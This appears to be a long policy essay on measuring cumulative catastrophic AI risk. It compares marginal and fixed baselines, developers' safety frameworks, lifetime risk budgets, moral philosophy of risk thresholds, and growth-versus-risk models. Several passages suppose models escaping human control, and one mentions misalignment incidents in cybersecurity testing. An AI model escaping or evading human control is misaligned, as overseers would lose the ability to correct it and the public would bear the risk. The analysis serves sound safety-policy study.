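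Suppose the chance of a catastrophe without modern AI is 1% a year. Ten models then come out, each able to do everything the last one could and a little more, and each raises the yearly chance by 0.3 percentage points. The rule is that no release may add more than 0.5 points.

| Model | Yearly probability after its release | Increase over the best model available | Increase over a world without modern AI |
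|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 4.0% | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |

All ten models pass when each is measured against the best model available, but together they add 3 percentage points of risk, six times the limit for one release. If the comparison is instead with a world without modern AI, the second model already fails. When the annual risk of catastrophe rises from 1% to 4%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years rises from 9.6% to 33.5%.

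If one developer makes all ten models, comparing each with its developer's previous model gives the same result as comparing it with the best available model. If two developers take turns, each new model is two steps ahead of its developer's last one, so it adds 0.6 points and fails, although it would pass a comparison with the rival's latest model. Under either baseline, a developer with a 0.6-point advance can pass by releasing it in two halves. Splitting the release gives no such advantage under a fixed baseline.

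A developer that uses a fixed baseline can still miss the total increase in risk if it assesses one model at a time. Suppose the ten models are dangerous in unrelated ways, one by helping with biology, for example, and another by helping with hacking. Each alone would add only 0.3 points of risk to a world without modern AI, so all ten would pass even though the total would rise by 3 points. Only an assessment of all the models together would show the full increase.

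### Gradual escalation

The Frontier Model Forum calls this accumulation "risk creep". In a 2025 report, it contrasts marginal assessments with static standards, which a developer sets once and never adjusts. A static standard is consistent, but it could hold a developer back while less careful rivals go ahead. The Forum doubts that developers could sustain one without industry-wide or international rules. Static standards also don't account for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum does not choose between the two approaches, but suggests that developers would benefit from a common one.

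In a 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper warns that a shift to post-AI baselines could make every model look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation comes close to a cap, but someone would still have to decide what level is unacceptable.

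The problem was still open in April 2026, when Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) asked in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* how to measure risk so that results are comparable between developers and also show how risk accumulates across all of them. They classed this as a shortcoming of implementation, not a gap in scientific knowledge.

An older European rule for transport systems also uses a moving baseline. Under GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This baseline cannot drift upwards because the permitted increase is zero, whereas the ten-model rule allows up to half a point each time. New transport systems also often replace older ones, whose risk then disappears, but a new AI model usually joins others that stay in service.

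### Competitors' models in company frameworks

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's clause was among the most detailed. It allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's clause, since replaced, allowed a similar step on the grounds that the company would add little to the risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall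 risk and press the US government to regulate.

The others were less specific about what they would do. Google DeepMind might apply weaker security to a model if public models with similar abilities had weaker security. Meta classed a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could each avoid the classification because the other existed. Microsoft and Amazon looked at how much a model added beyond what existing tools offered, and those tools could include rivals' models.

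Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably make these comparisons. It would have to establish that the rival's model had crossed a threshold and lacked equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals may also keep their safeguards secret.

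How much risk a model adds to a rival's depends on how the harm comes about. For misuse, a second poorly protected model adds little if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker in combination. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, tend to increase with the number of people using unsafe models. There is even less reason to discount the second model's risk for loss of control. If two models each independently have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second adds almost its full 1%.

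Accurate comparisons would not remove the danger of gradual escalation. They could also cause a sudden fall in standards, because one careless developer can give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would limit the fall, but the rival would still determine how low the standard could go.

### Anthropic's argument about falling behind

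Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, left other companies' language models out of the baseline, on the principle that a catastrophic risk from their models did not make the same risk acceptable from its own. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024 and made competition central to its reasoning when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

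The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic writes that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

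One company's marginal risk could even be negative, rather than just small. If a careful developer at the frontier makes the whole field safer, its departure could make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's chief executive makes the related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger depends heavily on how developers build their models and how societies govern them, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

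The argument depends on a developer correctly judging that it is safer than its rivals, and the developer has a commercial interest in thinking so. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), nevertheless accept that the collective problem is real. They think keeping the old promise to pause, together with its exception for competitors, would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that any increase in risk was small even when it was not. They prefer an open change of policy, but also think Anthropic's own logic should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

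The policy sets conditions for using marginal arguments. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it thinks they add little to the total. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give their approval.

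Anthropic has also promised to delay in two situations where competition is a weaker reason to proceed. Both involve highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads the race to such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay as needed until its own are as strong. It makes no such promise if even one close competitor is careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

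Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gave both absolute and marginal assessments, an approach Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The absolute ratings included information that a comparison between models could have missed, because new evidence can raise the estimated risk of old and new models alike without changing the difference between them. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing the greater uncertainty already discussed in the August report after incidents during cybersecurity testing.

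### Whether a rival's recklessness is an excuse

Critics of marginal arguments object that one company's recklessness does not entitle another to be reckless. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They note an occasional exception in biosecurity, where a laboratory may argue that working with a virus adds little risk if others already study it. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike frontier AI developers.

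The reply is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. If attackers can already download an equally useful model that nobody can recall, keeping a new one off the market denies legitimate users its benefits and may not prevent any attacks, even though the developer could say it had behaved responsibly.

That reply works when a release really makes no difference, which is harder to establish than it may seem. It also gives odd results when several companies use it at once. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, because exposure at the other four mines would still have been enough. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the five together caused the death. Courts in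 some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger if developers measure risk against the models they expect from competitors, because each could then behave recklessly in the expectation that others will too. A marginal comparison may help a developer decide whether acting alone would do any good, but it cannot show whether the combined result of all developers' decisions is acceptable.

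### The baseline for a lifetime budget

A lifetime budget needs to measure risk against a fixed baseline, which is a world without modern AI. For a danger that only AI creates, such as a model escaping human control, the baseline risk is zero. For a biological attack, the budget would cover the whole increase in risk due to AI, but not attacks that would have happened anyway.

The baseline should hold AI fixed while letting the rest of the world change. This would meet the Forum's objection that threats also change for reasons other than AI. Anthropic already makes this kind of comparison in one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Assessors could allow for new vaccines or new terrorist groups while assuming that AI had not advanced since 2023. However, such a world will become harder to imagine as society comes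 to depend on newer models.

If the baseline moved, models would stop being counted while they were still causing risk. If all ten models in the example stayed in service and together added 3 percentage points of risk a year, they would use up a 5% lifetime budget in about 20 months. A developer that treated the first nine as part of the background would count only the tenth's 0.3 points a year and would calculate that the budget would last about 17 years.

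Measuring risk against rivals' models can also leave some of it uncounted. Suppose two companies each have a model that alone would create a 0.4% risk of catastrophe, and the two models together create a 0.5% risk. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to the other's, each records 0.1%. Together they record 0.2%, which leaves out 0.3 percentage points of the total. If they instead counted the models in order of release, they would record 0.4% for the first and 0.1% for the second. That gives the right total but assigns very different amounts of risk to similar models. How companies should share a cap is a separate problem, but the risks they record have to add up to the total risk.

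A developer with some of its risk budget left could still use a marginal comparison to decide whether a release was worth the risk. Once it had used up the budget, it could not take on more risk just because a rival had an equally dangerous model.

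## The case for capping total risk

A cap on total risk can force a developer to hold back a model that is no more dangerous than the ones it has already released. The case for accepting such a rule rests on four premises:

1. People care whether the catastrophe ever happens, not which release causes it.
2. Nobody can undo the catastrophe, so the benefits of other releases cannot make up for it.
3. Releases that each pass a threshold can together carry a risk that people would refuse as a single gamble.
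4. Dividing an unacceptable gamble into smaller ones does not make it acceptable.

If all four are true, a rule must limit the total risk as well as the risk of each release. The arithmetic of cumulative risk shows how small hazards add up, but the rest of the argument is open to dispute, especially the claim that dividing a gamble into parts makes no difference.

### An upgrade in ten steps

Suppose a developer has built an upgrade with a 2% hazard. Under a threshold of 0.5% per release, the developer cannot release it. If the developer splits the upgrade into ten smaller releases with a hazard of 0.2% each, each one passes. The chance that at least one of the ten causes the catastrophe is 1 − 0.998^10, or 1.98%, almost the same as the 2% hazard of the original upgrade. With a cap of 1.5% on the total risk, the developer could make the first seven releases but not the eighth.

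The developer doesn't have to be trying to evade the rule. Small, frequent releases are already normal. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Small steps can also make development safer. A developer can watch how people use the first version and fix problems before releasing the next, so the later hazards may fall below 0.2%. A budget would reward this, because safer releases use less of it. A threshold of 0.5% permits all ten steps whether or not the developer learns anything from them.

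The example works best for dangers that come from moving to new abilities, such as a model turning out to be capable of escaping human control. By the tenth step, the first nine have passed without disaster, and only the last increase in ability is new. The example works less well for misuse, because after the tenth step attackers have everything the full upgrade would have given them. The tenth model's absolute risk could then be close to 2%, which would exceed the threshold. In that case, splitting the upgrade would help only a developer that measured each model's risk against the previous one.

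### Two skiers

Philosophers have found the same problem in moral rules, though their papers on it are not about AI policy. Most of the papers discuss absolute prohibitions, such as a rule against ever killing an innocent person. It is unclear how to apply such a rule to an act that only might break it. Almost everything is forbidden if any chance of breaking the rule is enough to forbid an act, but the rule almost never applies if certainty is required. The obvious compromise is to permit an act when the probability that it breaks the rule is below some threshold.

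Jackson and Smith (2006) test this compromise in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman thinks it right to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but never to kill someone who is a threat by accident, and cannot tell which kind of threat the skiers are.

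Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, the marksman ought to shoot each skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, so by the same threshold it is wrong to shoot both. If the marksman could kill both skiers with a single bullet, the threshold would seem to forbid that one shot but allow two separate shots, just as it forbids one large upgrade but allows ten small ones.

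Jackson and Smith used this contradiction to argue against absolute moral rules. A supporter of a cap on total risk would instead keep the threshold and apply it to the combined risk of both shots.

### Courts and juries

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, rejects applying a risk threshold to whole sequences of acts. Suppose there is an absolute rule against punishing the innocent, with a threshold of 5%. An extremely cautious court system convicts people only when their chance of being innocent is below 0.005%. If each convicted defendant's chance of innocence were just under that limit, the chance of at least one wrongful conviction would still pass 5% after about 1,026 convictions. A cap on the whole sequence would therefore rule out almost any justice system for a large society.

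Huemer also asks whose acts should count toward the total, and neither of the two options seems sensible for a court. If all juries share one limit on total risk, they will need stronger and stronger proof of guilt as the number of trials grows. If each jury counts only its own verdicts, a new jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would have to be 99% sure.

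The comparison with courts is weaker for human extinction. Courts continue after a wrongful conviction, and one such conviction is far better than a thousand, so the number of wrongful convictions matters much more than whether one ever occurs. Extinction can happen only once, so the figure that matters is the chance of its ever happening. Huemer's example shows that the argument for a cap does not extend to every serious harm, but the argument still applies to extinction.

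The problem of the two juries also applies to risk budgets. Two companies could have equally dangerous models, and only the one with some budget left could release its model. This is less troubling for companies than for defendants, because defendants are entitled to a verdict on their own case regardless of the jury's earlier verdicts, and a company has no similar right to sell a product that endangers everyone.

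Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute rules and weigh every risk by its probability. A 0.2% chance of catastrophe then counts a tenth as much as a 2% chance, so ten small steps count the same as one large one and nobody gains by splitting an upgrade. But this approach doesn't cap total risk either. If the benefits of each release outweigh its risk, and the benefits simply add up, then the benefits of forty releases outweigh their combined risk as well. Someone who would refuse an 18.2% risk to release one product might accept it to release forty, so a fair comparison between a series and a single gamble has to include the benefits of the whole series.

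### Risks to the same people

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold for single acts. They argue that the contradiction disappears if a moral rule is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 4% risk of being shot while innocent, which is below the threshold, and neither is entitled to object to the risk to the other. The 7.8% is not a risk to any particular person, so the marksman may shoot both.

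This defence fails when the same person bears every risk. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes a patient with three conditions, each needing a different drug. Each drug's chance of harming the patient is below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of them will is above it. Huemer notices the same problem and says such cases are rarer than those in which the risks fall on different people.

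Releases that risk a global catastrophe usually expose the same people each time. If the catastrophe is human extinction, everyone alive faces a 0.5% risk from the first release and an 18.2% risk from all forty. A person who can object to a large risk from one release can object equally to the same risk from forty. So when applied to extinction, the best-known defence of thresholds for single acts is an argument for limiting the total risk.

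The defence has a different weakness when the catastrophe is smaller. Even an event certain to kill 1,000 people at random would expose each of the world's eight billion people to a risk of only 1 in 8 million, so a threshold based on individual risk would hardly restrict it. Huemer illustrates the problem with a soldier who can end a war in several ways, including shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian and destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million innocent people in each. If nobody may be exposed to a risk above 10%, the soldier may destroy the city but not shoot the man.

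### Whether earlier choices count

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that a person can keep absolute priorities when outcomes are uncertain by using expected utility theory, the standard method of weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Their example of such a priority is saving a life over preventing any number of mild headaches.

Lee-Stronach's thesis describes one way to make this work. Curing more headaches always adds some value, but the total never reaches the value of a life. In one example, saving a life is worth 10 units, and a donation that cures a large number of headaches is worth about 5. A 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1 units, so the donor should cure the headaches rather than take that chance.

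Such a ceiling could also justify a limit on the total risk from AI, although Lazar and Lee-Stronach do not draw that conclusion. Suppose all the benefits AI could ever bring people would justify at most a 5% risk of catastrophe. Then no series of releases with a higher total risk is justified, however attractive each release looks. A developer that correctly weighed each release's added benefits against its hazard would stay within 5% without a cap, but one that only checked each hazard against a fixed threshold might exceed it.

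The theory must still specify whether earlier choices count. Suppose the donor who cured the headaches receives the same amount to give away again. If the first donation counts, further headache cures add almost nothing, so the money should go towards saving a life. If it doesn't, the donor should cure headaches again.

Lee-Stronach finds problems with both answers. If earlier choices never count, a donor can make the same gift worth more by paying in instalments, because each instalment starts again from zero. Splitting the upgrade works the same way. If earlier choices always count, the value of curing a headache today might depend on every headache that anyone has ever cured. Lee-Stronach suggests a middle course, assessing choices together when the same people's claims compete across them. On that view, releases that could cause a global catastrophe should be assessed together, since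 everyone alive has a stake in all of them.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, takes the opposite view, at least for absolute moral rules. Such rules forbid telling a lie now even to keep oneself from telling five later, which suggests that they apply to each choice separately. If so, a series of permissible choices is permissible whatever its total risk.

To support this, Tarsney imagines a thousand people who each take a 1% risk of killing a different innocent person in order to save ten others. If it is permissible for one of them to do this, it is permissible for all of them, although at least one innocent person will almost certainly die. And if a thousand people may each do it once, one person may do it a thousand times. Otherwise, some people would have fewer rights than others because they had used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget", which Tarsney finds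 implausible.

The thousand risks in this example fall on a thousand different people. If they all fell on one person, that person would almost certainly die, and the series would be much harder to call acceptable. Tarsney's view also has an awkward consequence, which Tarsney admits. A marksman who could shoot the skiers separately is permitted to kill both with one bullet, but a marksman whose only option is the single bullet is not. Even so, if only single choices matter, a cap on the whole series has no moral basis of this kind.

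### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, applies the ethics of risk to AI. He describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a passenger and two family members in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse a jump that would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone on board.

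Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision about GPT-5, which was still to come when the paper was written. The model's possible benefits were much greater than five minutes saved, but so was the possible loss. There was also no reliable estimate of the danger, and OpenAI, unlike the taxi driver, had not asked the people who might be harmed.

No one can avoid all risk, and Häggström accepts that some probability of extinction is too small to worry about. A probability of one in a million, which amounts to 8,000 deaths on average in a world of eight billion people, is harder to judge. He takes that figure very seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

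The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against using such a figure to approve individual models. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. If independent releases each carry a 2% risk, the cumulative risk of extinction passes 50% at the thirty-fifth release. Aaronson's 2% was a tolerance for AI development as a whole, so it is much closer to a lifetime budget than to a per-release threshold.

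Häggström estimates that the current risk is already in double-digit percentages and considers this far more than is tolerable. The paper proposes strict regulation and international agreements, but not a budget.

Häggström thinks AI companies need democratic consent from a well-informed public for the risks they take. Requiring every individual's consent would give each person a veto and make any large project impossible. Voters could more easily consent to a cap on total risk than to a per-release threshold. If they are offered a limit of 0.5% per release, they learn little about the danger they are accepting unless they also know how many releases there will be.

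### Disasters that society can survive

Extinction or a permanent loss of human control would be irreversible. But society would recover from many of the events that companies and lawmakers call catastrophic, including most of those covered by California's SB 53, even though any deaths would be permanent. A similar disaster could then happen again.

People often tolerate a near-certainty of smaller tragedies. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, observes that someone who drives to the shop for popcorn runs a slight risk of killing a pedestrian. If enough people make such trips, one of them will eventually kill someone. Hardly anyone concludes that driving should stop once the cumulative risk of a first death reaches 5%. It is more sensible to try to reduce the number of deaths each year.

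For disasters of this kind, a budget could limit the expected harm instead of the chance that at least one occurs. Forty releases, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, would cause 0.2 disasters on average if development continued after any disaster. If each disaster killed 100 people on average, the expected death toll would be 20. A regulator could compare this figure with the benefits of the series, and could also set a yearly limit. The argument for a fixed cap on the probability of any catastrophe is much stronger for extinction than for the broader range of disasters covered by current rules.

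### Catastrophes from other causes

If what matters is whether the catastrophe ever happens, its cause should not matter much. Extinction through a natural pandemic would be as bad as extinction through AI. Aaronson accepted a 2% risk because he thought AI might save humanity from other dangers.

Suppose the chance of extinction from all other causes is 10% without further AI development. Advanced AI would cut this to 3% but add an independent 5% risk of its own, so the overall risk would fall to about 7.9%. A 2% cap on AI risk would prevent this development, even though advanced AI would make extinction less likely. The cap could let developers subtract the risks their models reduce, but then a company could justify a dangerous release with optimistic guesses about future cures and vaccines.

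Another difficulty with capping the risk from all causes together is that every available option might exceed the cap. Lee-Stronach raises a similar objection to the philosopher Patrick Hawley's rule, which starts by eliminating every option that is too risky. In Lee-Stronach's example, a doctor has to treat thirty patients, and every way of doing so breaks one of the doctor's absolute rules, so no option is left. A cap on AI risk alone avoids this problem, since a developer can always comply by releasing nothing more, but it may sometimes forbid the safer option.

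### Moving the arbitrary line

Any limit on risk can look arbitrary. Tarsney asks why an act should be acceptable when the chance of breaking a moral rule is 27% and forbidden when it is 28%. A lifetime cap has the same weakness, because a total risk of 5.1% is hardly worse than one of 4.9%. Tarsney derives a less arbitrary threshold for some moral choices from a principle of rational choice, but in the simplest case it is 50%, which would be an extraordinary risk of human extinction to accept.

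One advantage of a cap over a per-release threshold is that people can debate it directly, as the amount of danger that would be worth accepting for everything AI might bring. A threshold of 0.5% per release does not specify that amount.

The advantage disappears if the cap resets every few years. A 5% cap that reset each decade would permit a total risk of 22.6% over fifty years, so it would be open to the same objection as a per-release threshold. A lifetime cap therefore has to cover the whole course of development, including releases by people who had no part in setting it. There is a separate dispute about whether risks that humanity has already survived should still count against the cap.

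### A stricter threshold

If the number of releases is known, a strict enough per-release threshold can cap total risk just as a budget would, without anyone having to keep a running total. For example, a threshold of about 0.13% per release would keep the total risk from forty releases to 5%.

However, a developer could still pass a stricter threshold by splitting an upgrade into more pieces. The upgrade with a 2% hazard could pass a threshold of 0.13% in sixteen steps of 0.125% each, and the total risk would again be 1.98%. A limit that depended on the size of each step would be harder to evade. For example, a rule might allow a hazard of 0.1% for each doubling of effective compute, and half that for a release covering half a doubling. Splitting an upgrade would then give the developer no advantage, but the total risk could still grow for as long as the models kept growing.

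A per-release risk threshold would cap total risk over any number of releases if it fell quickly enough from one release to the next. To decide how quickly it should fall, someone would first have to choose a cap on total risk, which is a lifetime budget.

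## The case for judging only the next release

Under a lifetime budget, a developer can lose permission to release a model because of risks that people have already survived. Those risks are over, so it may seem irrational to count them against the next release. A cap on risk also leaves out how much people would gain from the next model and lose by waiting for it.

### Two developers with the same model

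Suppose an established developer and a newcomer have built identical models, each with a hazard of 0.2%, and each developer has a 5-point budget. The established developer has already used 4.9 points on releases that did no harm, while the newcomer has used none. The established developer may not release its model, because its total would reach 5.1 points, but the newcomer may, even though the two releases would be equally dangerous and equally useful.

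The case against this result has three premises:

1. Nobody can change the outcome of a release that is already over.
2. A rational choice depends only on consequences that are still to come.
3. The two releases would have the same consequences from now on.

If all three are true, there is no reason to allow one release and forbid the other. The 5.1% is the chance of a catastrophe as someone would have assessed it before the established developer's first release. The earlier releases have since passed safely, so going ahead now carries a risk of 0.2%, the same as for the newcomer. Similarly, a driver with forty years of safe journeys has no reason to stop just because the risks of those journeys add up to a large number.

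A developer's record can be evidence about its next model, but the 0.2% estimate should already include that evidence. If anything, a long safe record is a reason to trust a developer, yet the lifetime budget restricts the developer that has one.

The first premise doesn't cover all the risk already counted, because some of it comes from old models still in service. If 1 of the established developer's 4.9 points comes from future use of those models, that risk still lies ahead. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to retire an old model before releasing a new one. The risk behind the other 3.9 points has passed, so the argument applies to them in full.

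### A promise made in advance

The third premise is false if the established developer has promised to stay within the cap. Suppose voters accepted AI development on the understanding that its total risk would not exceed 5%. Unlike the newcomer's release, the established developer's release would break that agreement and make later promises less credible, which is a future consequence like any other.

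A developer might make such a promise to avoid drifting, one release at a time, into a total risk it would have refused at the start. Forty releases, each with a 0.5% hazard, carry a total risk of 18.2%, which the developer can refuse before the first one. On each release day, however, it is deciding on only a 0.5% risk, and the earlier risks no longer seem to matter. A cap is set while all the risk is still ahead, when even someone who cares only about the future has reason to count the total.

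Mathematicians who study planning under uncertainty have analysed this kind of conflict. They call a series of decisions time consistent if the plan best at the start remains best at every later stage. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) explain in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* that plans which only minimise expected cost are normally time consistent. At each stage, the planner needs to know only the current state of the system, such as the amount of stock in hand.

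That changes if the planner must also keep the probability of a bad final outcome below a limit. If the planner applies the same limit again at each stage and looks only at the current state, the original plan may no longer be the best one. For AI, the current state might be "no catastrophe so far", which is true of both the newcomer and the established developer and doesn't show how much of the original 5% is left.

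The solution is to track more information. The 2010 paper used the whole probability distribution of the system's state, which is usually too complex to compute with. A follow-up by Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, replaced it with a running allowance. The allowance rises or falls with events, but its expected value stays the same.

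Applied to AI, the allowance starts at 5%. If a catastrophe happens, it has to jump to 100% to cover it, so it must fall slightly after every safe release to keep the average at 5%. A safe release with a hazard of 0.2% would lower it to 4.81%. If *C* is the original cap and *R* is the cumulative risk of the releases so far, as assessed at the start, the most risk the developer may still take is

$$F = \frac{C-R}{1-R}$$

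This comes to the full 5% for the newcomer but only about 0.105% for the established developer, for whom a model with a 0.2% hazard is still too dangerous. A lifetime cap can therefore be rewritten as a limit on future risk alone, without changing which releases it allows.

This answers only part of the objection. A critic can still ask why one developer's future risk must stay below 0.105% when the other's may reach 5%. The mathematics shows how to keep to a limit, but the reason for keeping to it has to come from the promise or from the original case for limiting the total.

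### A cap that starts again

The cap could instead be restated to cover only future risk, which would treat the two developers alike. At any date, the risk from all the releases a developer still plans to make would have to be below 5%.

A lifetime risk budget can fail to limit total risk when a developer changes its plans. Suppose the budget is 5% and a developer plans forty equally risky releases that would use all of it. After thirty safe releases, the remaining ten carry a total risk of only about 1.3%, so the developer could add thirty more and stay within the budget. If it kept extending its plan this way, every version would satisfy the budget, but the cumulative risk, as assessed at the start, would climb towards 100%.

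The rule is weakest if each safe release restores the full allowance and the developer plans only one release at a time. The developer could then take a 5% risk with every release, so the cap would become a per-release threshold ten times looser than 0.5%. Forty independent releases could carry a total risk of 87%.

Surviving earlier releases is also a poor reason to grant a new risk allowance when the catastrophe is extinction. Even if those releases were reckless, anyone asking for a new allowance will have survived all of them, so a cap that resets after every success would reset before every new release.

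### Risk in exchange for growth

The second argument for judging each release separately is that its risk should be weighed against its benefits. A 0.2% hazard might be worth accepting if the release led to a cure for cancer, but not if it only made a chatbot slightly more entertaining. Even a developer with plenty of its risk budget left therefore needs a reason to take a risk.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies this trade-off for AI as a whole. In his simple model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year but also has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Jones tries 1% and 2% for that chance and describes both as made up. Society chooses how many years' worth of AI growth to accept. All the growth and danger then arrive at once, and any survivors keep the higher consumption for ever.

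In this model, it is worth continuing as long as

$$\delta \times v(c) \le g$$

Here *g* is the yearly growth from AI, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about six for the United States, where typical estimates value a year of life at $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000 per person.

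The rule contains no term for the risk people have already run. The probability of having survived so far affects the gains and losses from another year equally, so it cancels out. Jones's planner would treat the established developer and the newcomer alike if people were equally rich in both cases. But as people become richer, a year of life is worth more to them, so the rule gets stricter.

How quickly it gets stricter depends on a parameter, *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1 and the yearly risk is 1%, society should accept forty years of growth, which would raise consumption 55-fold with a 33% total chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start in either case.

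In his second model, Jones assumes that the danger comes all at once, when society adopts AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The effective discount rate, before allowing for deaths, is 1% a year.

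| *γ* | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because consumption can benefit a person only up to a limit. Longer lives justify much more risk, because halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a gain in the same units as the loss from extinction.

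These figures depend on debatable choices. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if the death rate halves.

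The model also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to allow pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and in the corrected results pausing is the best choice in some cases.

All the limits in the table apply to adopting AI, not to releasing one model, so they are closer to a lifetime budget than to a per-release threshold. Someone might use them to choose the size of such a budget, but they range from 1.9% to 95.1%, so the choice depends heavily on what AI will do for people.

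### The cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts more emphasis on the people who would die while waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, so refusing the operation is not safe either.

The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. It assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

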